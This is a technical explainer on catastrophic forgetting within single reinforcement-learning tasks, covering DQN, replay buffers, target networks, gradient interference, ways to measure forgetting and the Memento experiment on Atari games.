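# Catastrophic forgetting in deep reinforcement learning and its effect on uncertainty estimates

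## How a deep Q-network learns

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a neural network trains on other data and loses much of the performance it had learned earlier. In the standard case, a network learns one task, then a second, and can no longer do the first. In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, the same thing can happen within one task, even one video game, because the agent's own behaviour determines what data it trains on, and that behaviour keeps changing. This forgetting also bears on the common assumption that more training leaves a network with less to be uncertain about.

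The deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm from 2013, is simple enough to show how this works. The examples below use an even simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart.

### The vocabulary, in CartPole

In CartPole, a pole is hinged to a cart that runs along a frictionless track, and the agent (the program that makes the decisions) pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The standard rules are on the *Cart Pole* documentation page of Gymnasium, a free library of practice tasks.

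The *state* is the situation the agent is in at one moment. In CartPole it consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An *action* is a choice the agent can make, which in CartPole is to push the cart left or right. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, which here is +1 for every time step, including the last. An *episode* is one attempt at the task. It begins with the pole almost upright and the cart almost still, and it ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. A crude example is always pushing towards the side the pole leans to.

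Rewards that come later usually count for less. A reward that arrives *k* steps later is multiplied by γ to the power *k*, where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Paszke and Towers (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning (DQN) Tutorial*, set γ to 0.99 for CartPole, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value.

The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected total of future rewards after taking that action, with later rewards discounted. It also depends on how the agent acts afterwards, and the Q-values worth learning assume that it takes the best actions from then on. With γ at 0.99, a push after which the agent can collect only ten more rewards has a Q-value of about 9.6, while a push after which the pole could stay up forever has a Q-value of 100. An agent that knew all the correct Q-values could choose the push with the larger Q-value at each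 step, without any further planning.

### The Q-learning update

Of course, the agent starts out without the correct Q-values. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a way of improving a set of guesses from experience. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe the basic step. The agent is in state *s*, takes action *a*, receives reward *r* and lands in the next state *s′*. These four items together make up a *transition*. The agent then changes one guess:

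$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

The first part inside the brackets, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, is the *target*, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the highest current Q-value estimate in the next state. The whole bracket is the *temporal-difference (TD) error*, the gap between the predicted Q-value and its target. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap one update closes.

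Suppose the pole leans slightly to the right and the current guess for "push right" is 20. The agent pushes right and receives a reward of 1. In the next state, the guesses are 22 for a left push and 25 for a right push. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 25 = 25.75, so the TD error is 5.75. With α at 0.1, the new guess is 20 + 0.1 × 5.75 = 20.575.

Now suppose the same push had made the pole fall. There are no rewards after a fall, so the target is 1, the TD error is −19, and the guess drops to 18.1. Later updates can lower the table's values for earlier states too, one step back per update. The drop doesn't always spread far, because the target uses only the *best* action in the next state. If a left push would have saved the pole there, the state before it correctly keeps its high value.

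The target itself depends on an estimate, which is called *bootstrapping*, so an error in the value of one state can spread to the states that lead to it.

### A table and a network

The oldest way to store Q-values is a table with one entry for each state-action pair. CartPole's state consists of four continuous numbers, so their ranges must be divided into intervals to fit in a table. Ten intervals per number, for example, would give 10,000 states, and with two actions the table would have 20,000 entries.

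The update rule in Watkins and Dayan changes only the value of the state-action pair the agent has just tried. Suppose the agent learns what to do when the pole leans 10 degrees, then balances so well that the pole never leans that far again. The entries for 10 degrees stay exactly as they were, even after a million more steps near the upright position. They may go out of date if the agent finds better actions in the states that follow, but training on other states cannot make them worse.

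Tables also come with a guarantee. Watkins and Dayan proved that the guesses converge, with probability 1, to the correct Q-values of the best policy under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and each pair has its own entry.
- The rewards have an upper and lower limit, and either γ is below 1 or every episode is sure to end eventually.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
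- For each pair, the learning rates over successive visits add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

The last condition means that the learning rate has to shrink, but slowly. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy it. A constant 0.1 does not, because its squares add up to infinity, and with random rewards the guesses would keep jittering forever. The third condition is obviously out of reach for any real agent, and the two authors concede that it is a strong one. They add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less in the random environments their theorem covers. (A table with rounding falls a little outside the theorem, because slightly different states share a cell.)

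An Atari game has far too many possible screens to list in a table, and an agent will hardly ever see exactly the same one twice. It has to apply what it learns from one screen to similar screens. A neural network makes this possible, unlike a table. The network takes the state as input and computes the Q-values from a fixed set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. The network in Paszke and Towers's CartPole tutorial has four inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units each, and two outputs, one per action. It uses the same 17,410 weights to predict the Q-values for every state.

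Training a network means changing its weights so that a particular prediction moves closer to its target. Other predictions depend on the same weights, so they move too. In a toy model with two weights, the predicted value of a state is the sum of two features of that state, each multiplied by a weight. Both weights start at 10. State E, from early in the episode, has features 1 and 0.5. State L, from late in the episode, has features 0.5 and 1. Both have a predicted value of 15. The agent then trains on L alone, with a target of 5 and a learning rate of 0.1. One gradient step (a small change of the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest) lowers the weights to 9.5 and 9. The prediction for L falls to 13.75, closer to its target. The prediction for E also falls, to 14, although the agent has learned nothing about E.

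If E resembles L, this change is useful generalization, which is the reason for using a network. But if the correct value of E was 15, the update has made the estimate less accurate. In a table, the entry for E would still be 15.

The convergence proof also no longer applies when a neural network replaces the table. Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with representations other than a table. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, likewise warn that approximation errors can make the estimates diverge, meaning that they move away from the correct values instead of settling on them.

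### The DQN algorithm

DQN is an attempt to make Q-learning work with a neural network anyway. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained networks on seven Atari games, using only the screen images and the score. DQN used the same network design and settings for every game, and it beat all earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three. A 2015 version covered 49 games and made one important addition, the frozen copy described in step 4 below.

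The algorithm repeats a short loop. The numbers here are the CartPole settings of Paszke and Towers.

1. The agent picks an action by the *epsilon-greedy* rule. With probability ε it pushes in a random direction, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest predicted Q-value. The tutorial starts ε at 0.9 and lets it decay towards 0.01. After 2,500 steps it is about 0.34.
2. The agent carries out the action and stores the transition (state, action, reward, next state) in the *replay buffer*. The buffer holds 10,000 transitions, and once it is full, each new one pushes out the oldest.
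3. The program draws a random batch of 128 transitions from the buffer, all with equal probability.
4. For each transition in the batch, the program computes a target: the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. This Q-value comes from an older, frozen copy of the network, the *target network*. If the pole fell, the target is the reward alone.
5. The network predicts the Q-value of each stored state and action, and one gradient step changes its weights so as to reduce the TD errors across the batch.
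6. At regular intervals, the program copies the current weights into the target network.

With θ for the current weights and θ⁻ for the frozen ones, the quantity that step 5 reduces is the average over the batch of

$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2$$

Implementations differ in the details. The tutorial blends 0.5% of the current weights into the target network at every step instead of copying them all at once, so the target network changes slowly. It also replaces the squared error with a function that grows more slowly for large errors, which limits the influence of a few very inaccurate guesses. For Atari, Mnih and colleagues used batches of 32 and a buffer of the most recent million frames. According to Roderick and colleagues, the original code for the 2015 version first collects 50,000 steps of random play, then takes one gradient step for every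 four steps in the game.

### What the buffer and the frozen copy are for

Without a buffer, the agent would train on each transition as it came in. Consecutive moments of CartPole are nearly identical, so the network would see many examples in a row with the pole leaning left, then many with it leaning right. Standard training methods for neural networks assume that examples are independent and come from a fixed source, and these examples meet neither condition. Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018) explain in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* that an agent's data keeps shifting even within a single task because successive experiences resemble each other and the policy changes as the agent learns.

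Mnih and colleagues were particularly worried about a feedback loop between the network's weights and its training data. If moving left is the best action under the current weights, most of the new data comes from the left-hand side of the screen. A small change in the weights can make moving right the best action, and then most of the new data comes from the right. Random batches from a large buffer break up runs of similar examples and average the data over many past policies. The agent also learns more from each transition because it can train on it many times. Kaplanis and colleagues also credit the buffer with protecting the network against forgetting its older experience, because it mixes old data with new.

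With Q-learning, an agent can learn from moves made by a policy it has since abandoned, because the target uses the best action in the next state, whatever the agent actually did there. Watkins and Dayan pointed out that the transitions need not be consecutive. They also noted that repeatedly using old transitions biases learning towards the sample the agent happened to collect.

The buffer is also finite. In the CartPole tutorial, it has room for 500 episodes early in training, when the agent drops the pole after about 20 steps. Once the agent can balance the pole for the full 500 steps, the buffer holds only 20 episodes, all recent and successful. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that their buffer discards old transitions regardless of importance, and suggested sampling the most instructive ones more often, an idea that later became prioritized replay.

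The frozen copy deals with a different problem, which comes from bootstrapping with shared weights. In the earlier example, the prediction was 20, the best next value was 25 and the target was 25.75. If a gradient step raises the prediction to 21, the best next value might also rise by 1, to 26, because the next state is only a moment later and gives the network almost the same input. A target computed from the same network would then be 26.74, so the gap would only shrink from 5.75 to 5.74. If this keeps happening, the predictions can climb a long way without any new evidence. With a frozen copy, the target stays at 25.75 and the gap shrinks to 4.75.

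In the 2013 pseudocode, the targets still come from the current weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the now usual explanation for the 2015 design, which is that replay breaks the correlation between consecutive updates and the frozen copy keeps the target from shifting with every gradient step. The DeepMind team also tested replay and the frozen copy separately and together on five games. Each improved the scores by itself, and the combination improved them far more. Neither gives each state its own weights, so an update on one state can still change the predictions for all the others.

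How far to trust those predictions depends on how uncertain they are, and there are two kinds of uncertainty. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates both with a coin. Uncertainty about the coin's bias is *epistemic*, and you can reduce it by tossing the coin more often. Even if you know the bias exactly, you are still uncertain how the next toss will land. This uncertainty is *aleatoric*, and no number of tosses will remove it.

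## What it means to forget within a single task

### From two tasks to one

In the older, two-task meaning of catastrophic forgetting, training on task B changes weights that task A depended on. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* by training a DQN agent on ten Atari games in turn, sometimes returning to a game. They scored each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level or better). With ordinary training, the total for all ten games stayed below 1, and the agent never learned to play more than one of them. The paper is better known for its remedy, elastic weight consolidation.

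Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to park a car in four layouts, one after another, for 500,000 steps each, starting with perpendicular spaces. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that discards its data after each round of updates, lost the ability to park in perpendicular spaces after the switch to diagonal ones. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains from a replay buffer as DQN does, kept that ability until about step 1.25 million. Its buffer held a million transitions, so by then only about a quarter of them came from perpendicular parking. When the layouts came in random order, the agents did about as well on each as agents trained on that layout alone, so the networks evidently had enough capacity to learn all four.

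Forgetting can also occur within a single environment. In *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built an environment with two unconnected rooms, each a 20 × 20 grid. The best route runs from the top left to the bottom right in room one, and in the opposite direction in room two. The network's input includes the room number, so it has the information needed to tell the rooms apart. A third of the way through training, the researchers moved a DQN agent from room one to room two, and its performance in room one collapsed. A simpler Q-learning agent, with completely separate features for the two rooms, maintained its performance in room one.

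That experiment still has a marked boundary, because somebody moves the agent. In an ordinary game, the agent's own progress can change the data it learns from. Once it can survive the first screen, much of its new data comes from the second. *Clustering-Based Weight Orthogonalization for Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the distribution of states shifts during training on a single task, and that one task can contain several sub-policies, which the network has to keep relearning. This forgetting is usually attributed to a combination of similar consecutive observations, a changing policy and moving targets, none of which requires a second task. Liu and colleagues call this explanation the conventional wisdom, and add that it is hard to verify in complex settings without an established way to measure interference during learning.

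### Earlier in the episode, or earlier in training

"Earlier states" can mean two different things, and the difference matters a great deal for what the network trains on.

*Early-episode states* are those near the start of an episode, such as the almost upright pole at the start of CartPole. Every episode passes through them, so they keep entering the buffer, but their share of it can shrink as the agent improves and episodes get longer. The first 20 steps are all the data when the pole always falls after 20 steps, but only 4% when episodes last 500 steps, or about five transitions in a batch of 128.

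*No-longer-visited states* are states that earlier policies visited but the current policy rarely or never reaches. In CartPole, for example, an expert policy rarely or never lets the pole lean 10 degrees. Once successful episodes have filled the replay buffer, no training step directly corrects the predictions for those states.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, designed a toy game around this problem. In Adventure Seeker, a player stands on a hill between positions 0 and 1, and each move shifts the player about 0.01 left or right, with some noise. The reward at each step is the player's position, but beyond 1 the player falls off and the episode ends. A simple policy solves the game by moving right below some threshold and left above it. A DQN quickly learned to avoid the fall, but with further training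 it collapsed into always moving right, and it kept falling off periodically. In CartPole, the DQN settled into a constant failure rate.

Lipton and colleagues point out that a bigger buffer only postpones the problem. Even if the agent keeps all its experience, the states it no longer visits make up a share of the data that shrinks toward zero. The agent then forgets the values that kept it away from those states, so it can return to them.

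The evidence for forgetting here is somewhat indirect, because the researchers counted falls and did not track the Q-values near the edge. They also tried sampling the catastrophic states more often, but this did not help, which is hard to explain if the only problem is missing data about the falls themselves. They think the agent also needs to learn about the danger zone leading up to a fall.

### A definition that can be measured

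To measure forgetting, one can pick a fixed set of *probe states* *P*, save a checkpoint of the network at time $t_0$, and compare it with the network at a later time *t*:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{s \in P}\left[e_t(s) - e_{t_0}(s)\right]$$

Here $e_t(s)$ is the size of the prediction error in state *s* at time *t*. A positive *F* means the predictions have become worse on average. Forgetting can also be measured with returns (total rewards), by starting episodes from the probe states with random exploration switched off and subtracting the later average return from the earlier one. Early-episode states and states the agent no longer visits need separate probe sets, since an average over both could hide a large loss in one of them.

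Choosing what to compare the predictions with is difficult. A simulator can estimate a state's true value by playing on from that state many times, but the value depends on the policy, which keeps changing. Ashley (2020), in *Understanding Forgetting in Artificial Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by fixing the policy. One of the test problems was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car always accelerated in its direction of movement, and the probes were 500 states drawn from 10 million recorded transitions.

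Liu and colleagues measured forgetting with less computation, using the change in squared TD error on a varied sample of stored transitions. Because of bootstrapping, the network can be wrong about two successive states and still have a small TD error. They accepted this limitation because they wanted to know whether an update worked against the agent's own training objective.

Measured forgetting also depends on the baseline. Nolle and colleagues take the final performance on each earlier task, subtract the performance right after training on it, and average the results. PPO scored −0.904, where −1 would mean going from always parking successfully to never doing so. Liu and colleagues compare the current policy with the best one so far, each evaluated on 50 episodes. The best of many noisy scores is partly luck, so even an agent that never changed could show a small "degradation". Comparing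 against a checkpoint chosen in advance avoids this problem.

When *F* is large, the weights can still hold some of the knowledge. Ashley trained a small network to recognize handwritten ones and twos, then threes and fours. Accuracy on ones and twos fell from 96% to 8%, but relearning them took 49 training steps on average, compared with 117 the first time.

*F* also does not identify the cause. To test whether missing data is the cause, one can train two copies of the checkpoint, one on the new data alone and one on a mixture that includes the probe states. If only the first copy gets worse on the probes, the missing data is the cause.

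### The dot product of two gradients

A short calculation shows when one update harms another state. Let $L_{early}$ be the loss (the average squared error being minimized) on early-episode states, and $L_{late}$ the loss on late ones. A gradient step of size α on the late states changes the weights from θ to

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{late}(\theta)$$

For a small step, the change in the early loss is approximately its gradient times the change in the weights:

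$$L_{early}(\theta') - L_{early}(\theta) \approx \nabla L_{early} \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = -\alpha\, \nabla L_{early} \cdot \nabla L_{late}$$

If the dot product is positive, training on the late states also lowers the early loss, which is useful generalization. If it is negative, the early loss rises. If it is zero, the early loss does not change to first order, as *Improving Performance in Reinforcement Learning by Breaking Generalization in Neural Networks* (2020) notes for its similar measure. In a table, two different entries share no weights, so their dot product is always zero. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) uses "interference" for both signs, constructive or destructive, though the word alone more often means the destructive kind.

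For Q-learning the product has an informative form. Take half the squared TD error as the loss, hold the targets fixed, and write δ for each TD error. Then

$$\nabla L_{early} \cdot \nabla L_{late} = \delta_{early}\,\delta_{late}\; \nabla Q_{early} \cdot \nabla Q_{late}$$

Two similar inputs usually have similar gradients, so the last product tends to be positive and the outcome depends on whether the two TD errors have the same sign. If both predictions are too high, lowering one helps correct the other, but if one is too high and the other too low, correcting either makes the other worse. The worst case is therefore a pair of states that look alike but need opposite corrections. The effect of similarity between whole tasks is less clear, and *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the link between forgetting and task similarity as still unquantified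 in reinforcement learning.

The toy network with two weights can serve as an illustration. States E and L both had a predicted value of 15, the target for L was 5, and one step at a learning rate of 0.1 lowered the prediction for E to 14. What this does to the loss on E depends on the correct value of E:

| Correct value of E | TD error of E | Dot product | Predicted change in loss | Actual change |
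|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −7 | 70 | −7 | −6.5 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 20 | +5 | −50 | +5 | +5.5 |

The middle row shows a weakness of the formula. If the network has already learned E perfectly, the gradient there is zero, so the formula predicts no harm to the knowledge one would most like to protect. The first step on L still does damage through the terms that the approximation leaves out. E then has an error, and the dot product for the next step on L is negative. Comparing the errors before and after an update, as Liu and colleagues do, avoids the approximation and takes less computation because it requires no gradients.

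Real batches mix early and late states. If a fraction *p* of the batch is early, the change in the early loss is about

$$-\alpha\left[\,p\,\|\nabla L_{early}\|^2 + (1-p)\,\nabla L_{early} \cdot \nabla L_{late}\right]$$

The first term always pushes the early loss down. In the last row of the table, E would have to make up about 62% of the batch for its loss to fall on the first step. With a smaller share, its loss rises for a while. But this network has two weights for two states, so it would eventually fit both with any fixed share above zero and small enough steps. With a share of zero, nothing corrects the error on E. It therefore matters a great deal whether a state is rare in the data or has disappeared from it.

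### Forgetting as inconsistency

In *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) define forgetting without using tasks or scores. Suppose a learner trains on data it generated from its own predictions. This data contains nothing new to the learner, so its predictions should stay the same on average. If they change on average, the learner has forgotten something.

To apply this, the researchers record the learner's predictions, make many copies of it, and let each copy train for *k* updates on outcomes sampled from its own predictions. They then average the predictions of all the copies. The *propensity to forget* is the divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the original predictions and this average:

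$$\Gamma_k(t) = D\left(q \,\|\, q_k^*\right)$$

Here *q* stands for the original predictions about the future and $q_k^*$ for the average after *k* simulated updates.

A learner that has seen a coin land heads three times and tails twice estimates the chance of heads as (3 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 4/7, the standard Bayesian answer if every bias was equally likely at first. If it imagines a head, the estimate becomes 5/8, and if it imagines a tail, 4/8. Weighted by the learner's current probabilities of heads and tails, 4/7 and 3/7, these average to exactly 4/7, so nothing is lost. Another learner remembers only the last toss and gives that face a 90% chance next time. After a head, its average prediction following one imagined toss is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% heads, down from 90% even though it has seen no new evidence. Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian learners have zero propensity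 to forget, even if their model of the world is wrong, but gradient descent offers no such guarantee.

This definition covers losses that don't show up as a drop in score. An agent can lose knowledge that its current behaviour does not use without its score changing. A classifier can lose the ability to recognize images it never trained on. An average score can also hide a loss when performance improves elsewhere. Conversely, an agent that changes its beliefs because of good new evidence has not necessarily forgotten anything.

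The reinforcement learning experiment trained DQN on CartPole for 200,000 steps with ten random seeds. It measured the propensity to forget using 1,000 copies of the agent and 40 simulated updates. This takes considerable compute and memory because each copy needs its own network, target network, optimizer state and buffer. The TD loss started low, rose as the agent met new situations, and then fell, and the propensity to forget followed a similar curve. The paper interprets forgetting as the mechanism by which the agent balances new knowledge against old. The curves alone don't establish that, because larger TD errors generally produce larger weight changes, so the two would probably rise together anyway.

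Very small replay buffers led to high and unstable forgetting. Larger buffers reduced it, but extremely large ones brought some of it back, which the paper attributes to outdated transitions. Very slow target updates made forgetting stable but prevented the agent from learning. Intermediate buffer sizes and update rates gave the best results for both forgetting and performance.

To apply the measure to DQN, they turned the Q-values into action probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between the values. If the Q-values of both actions fall by 30, the probabilities stay the same and the measure misses the change. The propensity is also a forecast based on simulated updates, so one still needs probe states to find out whether the values of particular states actually got worse.

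### Failures that can look the same

*Loss of plasticity* is a declining ability to learn new things. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) found that standard networks gradually get worse at learning as they keep training, until they learn no better than a shallow network. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes two forms, failing to fit new targets and failing to generalize to new inputs. The test is to give the old network and a freshly initialized one the same new task. In Ashley's digit experiment, the network that had already learned ones and twos needed 123 steps to learn threes and fours, and a fresh one needed 106. Its plasticity was therefore only slightly worse, although it had lost almost all its accuracy on the old digits.

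In practice, forgetting and plasticity loss are easy to confuse. *AltNet* (2025) notes that plasticity can decline even within a single task and that the precise cause is unknown, so it uses performance as a stand-in for plasticity. A falling score could mean forgetting, plasticity loss, or both.

Diverging values are another possibility. In CartPole with γ at 0.99, no correct Q-value can exceed 100, so predictions of 400 would clearly indicate divergence, especially on states the network is currently training on. Forgetting should instead produce accurate predictions on recent data and growing errors on states that have become rare. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC agents on three simulated control tasks with added noise. In the hardest noisy settings, unstable TD learning was the main cause of failure,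 ahead of gradual plasticity loss.

A network that overfits predicts well on the transitions it trains on, including old ones, but worse on similar states held out of the training data. A network that forgets gets worse on transitions it used to predict well. The two overlap a little, since Sanati and colleagues also count the loss of an earlier ability to generalize as forgetting. Reducing one problem can also make the other worse. Bengio and colleagues found that in TD learning, networks with little interaction between the gradients of different states often memorize their data. In the extreme case, the network would behave like a lookup table, which doesn't forget but can't generalize either.

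An agent that does poorly because it failed to explore has not forgotten anything. In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken earns points only by crossing a busy road. Lipton and colleagues' DQN explored at random for a few thousand episodes and scored zero. No earlier checkpoint would have done better, and the record of its experience would contain no successful crossing.

### A wrong value and a right action

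Suppose the correct Q-values in some state are 90 for pushing right and 80 for pushing left, and a checkpoint predicts both exactly. After training on other states, the network predicts 60 and 50, so both predictions are 30 too low. The agent still pushes right, and its return is unchanged if it also acts as before in the states that follow. The softmax probabilities don't change either.

This counts as forgetting under the error-based definition but not under the return-based one. The network is best described as having forgotten the values but kept the policy, which is a good reason to report both measures.

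Because of bootstrapping, the damage may not stay hidden. For example, a left push in the previous state might lead here and have a correct Q-value of 1 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.1, while a right push is worth 75. Now that the estimate here has fallen from 90 to 60, the target for the left push is only 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4. If the network trains on that transition, its prediction can sink below 75, and the agent will start making the wrong push one step before the state with the forgotten values. If the errors also narrow the gap between two actions' values, a small update can flip the agent's preference. Frequent flips of this kind are known as policy churn.

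Liu and colleagues measured how strongly interference, or damage to an agent's value estimates, correlates with lost performance. They trained 360 agents with target networks, varying the buffer size, the network width and the number of steps between target updates. The tasks were CartPole and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. The correlation was strong. But the researchers did not control for exploration or buffer contents, and they acknowledge that other factors also drive the degradation. They also used a variant of DQN that keeps the data-gathering policy fixed between target updates. A stable score is therefore weak evidence that the agent's value estimates are still accurate.

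## How late experience overwrites the values of earlier states

### The data follows the policy

Forgetting within a single game comes from a feedback loop. As the policy improves, the agent reaches different states, usually later ones, and transitions from those states replace the oldest ones in the replay buffer. Training on the new mixture changes the network's shared weights, which also changes its predictions for states not in the buffer, and this changes the policy again.

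The mixture of experience in the buffer can change quickly. The CartPole buffer of 10,000 steps at first holds about 500 failed episodes, and a random batch of 128 transitions contains about six falls. In a version of the task that stops each episode after 200 steps, a skilled agent fills the buffer with 50 episodes, none of which contains a fall. A batch contains about three falls after 25 of these episodes and none after 50.

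Atari agents use much larger buffers, but they also train for much longer. Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026) note in *Endpoint Replay* that nearly every algorithm of this type still follows DQN in sampling uniformly from a buffer of the last million transitions. A standard Atari run lasts 200 million frames, and the agent acts on every fourth frame, so the run produces 50 million transitions. At the end of the run, the buffer holds the last 2% of them.

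A good policy also produces repetitive data. *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (2026) gives the example of a half-trained robot whose gripper hovers over an object in almost the same pose, filling the buffer with thousands of near-identical transitions. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in world models, which are networks that learn to predict the environment. Late in training, most samples come from states along the best path, and predictions for states further away quickly get worse.

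A large replay buffer slows this overwriting but keeps data from outdated policies for longer, as *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) points out. Kaplanis and colleagues found that an agent with too small a buffer never reached stable performance in CartPole.

### An example with two weights

A linear model with two weights, like the earlier toy network, can illustrate what happens next. The early state has features (1, 0) and a true value of 1. The late state has features (0.8, 0.6) and a true value of 5. The weights start at (1, 0), so the model predicts the early state's value correctly but predicts 0.8 for the late state, which is 4.2 too low.

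Now train on the late state alone. Every gradient step moves the weights in the direction (0.8, 0.6), and the steps stop when the late prediction reaches 5:

$$(1,\,0) + 4.2 \times (0.8,\,0.6) = (4.36,\,2.52)$$

The late prediction is now correct, since 0.8 × 4.36 + 0.6 × 2.52 = 5. But the early prediction has gone from 1 to 4.36, even though the early state hasn't changed.

The model can fit both states, since the weights (1, 7) predict 1 for the early state and 5 for the late one. Gradient descent on the late data doesn't find these weights because here it ends at the weights nearest its starting point that fit that data. Those are (4.36, 2.52), which are 4.2 away, while (1, 7) also fits the late data but is 7 away.

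Adding weights helps only if the larger network represents the two states less alike. Because the late state's feature vector has length 1, fully fitting that state moves the early prediction by the size of the late error times the dot product of the two feature vectors. The dot product here is 0.8, so the early prediction moves by 4.2 × 0.8 = 3.36, however many weights the model has.

Adding early data helps. The next table shows the same example with a learning rate of 0.1 and different shares of the training data coming from the early state.

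| Share of early state in the data | Highest early prediction during training | Steps until it is back within 0.5 of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 143 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 557 |
| 1% | 4.3 | about 5,300 |
| 0% | 4.36 | never |

As in the earlier toy network, any share of early data above zero is eventually enough for the early prediction to recover. But recovery takes 37 times as long with a 1% share as with a 50% share, and in a real agent the data may well have changed again by then. Even with a 50% share, the early prediction temporarily more than doubles.

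Panahi and colleagues showed the same thing in a real network. They trained an agent on Pinball, a task of steering a ball around obstacles, and recorded 1,000 transitions from its finished policy. They then trained several networks to predict that policy's values. Two of these trained on all the data for 1,000 updates, then on a subset of about 100 transitions. In the first network's subset, every state whose value served as a target was also the starting state of another transition. In the second network's subset, none of these states started a transition, so no update corrected their values directly. The first network learned the right values for these states, and the second diverged.

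The two subsets also differed in transition length, with ten steps per transition in the first and one in the second. But a third network, trained throughout on all 1,000 single-step transitions, eventually learned the right values, so single steps were not the problem. The policy was fixed and the networks had the same architecture, which leaves the missing data as the likely cause. Bootstrapping probably made the damage much worse than in the linear example, because the drifting values were also the training targets.

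When Nolle and colleagues reversed the order of the four parking layouts, SAC again kept its old skills only while enough of the old data remained in the replay buffer. But Sanati and colleagues measured some forgetting even in networks trained on a fixed data distribution, so changing data is not the only cause.

### The Memento experiment

*On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether interference holds agents back within single Atari games. Other researchers had already suspected this of Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross a series of rooms full of traps and enemies, and rewards are rare. The agent was Rainbow, a version of DQN with several later improvements, plus a bonus reward for exploring. It quickly reached 6,600 points but was still stuck there after 200 million frames.

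The researchers then trained a second agent of the same design, which began every episode at the place where the first had got stuck. They called it the Memento agent, after the film about a man with amnesia. It trained only on what came after that place and had its own weights, so nothing it learned could damage the first agent's values for the earlier rooms. It reliably got past the plateau, whether it started with a copy of the first agent's weights or with random ones, and its highest score was 14,500 points.

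The first agent's buffer already contained experience from beyond the plateau, so it had not simply failed to discover the later part of the game. Neither longer training nor doubling the capacity of its network reliably got it past 6,600 points. The second agent also helped in Gravitar and Venture, two other games that are hard to explore. In Private Eye it scored slightly lower than the first agent, which the researchers attributed to the game's countdown timer.

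To repeat the experiment across the whole Atari collection, they needed an automatic way to pick the starting point. They took one episode from the trained agent's buffer and chose the earliest moment at which the score reached its maximum for that episode. These were the results:

| Agent | Median change in score over the original agent |
|---|---|
| Rainbow, second agent from one starting state | +25.0% |
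| Rainbow, second agent from several starting states | +11.9% |
| DQN, second agent from one starting state | +17.0% |
| Rainbow, original agent with twice the training | +3.3% |
| Rainbow, original agent with twice the capacity | +7.4%, or none |

With a single starting state, the second agent improved the score in about three quarters of the games, for both Rainbow and DQN. The last row has two values because Fedus and colleagues report a median gain of 7.4% in the main text but say in an appendix caption that there was no median gain. Both values are far below 25%, so the argument holds whichever is right. The second agent needed only 5 million frames to match the gain that the original agent made with 200 million extra frames.

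An earlier workshop talk on the same work, *MEMENTO* (2019), has more direct evidence about capacity. The researchers divided Montezuma's Revenge into segments by score, learned a separate value function for each segment, and got better results than with a single agent. They then distilled these value functions into one network by training it to imitate them. This network had the same capacity as the single agent's network, so a network of that size could represent the better solution, even though ordinary training hadn't found it.

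However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of forgetting from the effect of extra practice. The second agent is free to forget the early game completely, but it also gets far more practice at the new part, because all of its data comes from beyond the plateau. The original agent spends most of each episode getting there, and doubling its training doesn't make up for this. Fedus and colleagues themselves compare their result to Go-Explore, an algorithm that makes progress in hard games by returning the agent to the edge of what it has explored and exploring from there. Its success suggests that a better starting point helps a lot even without interference.

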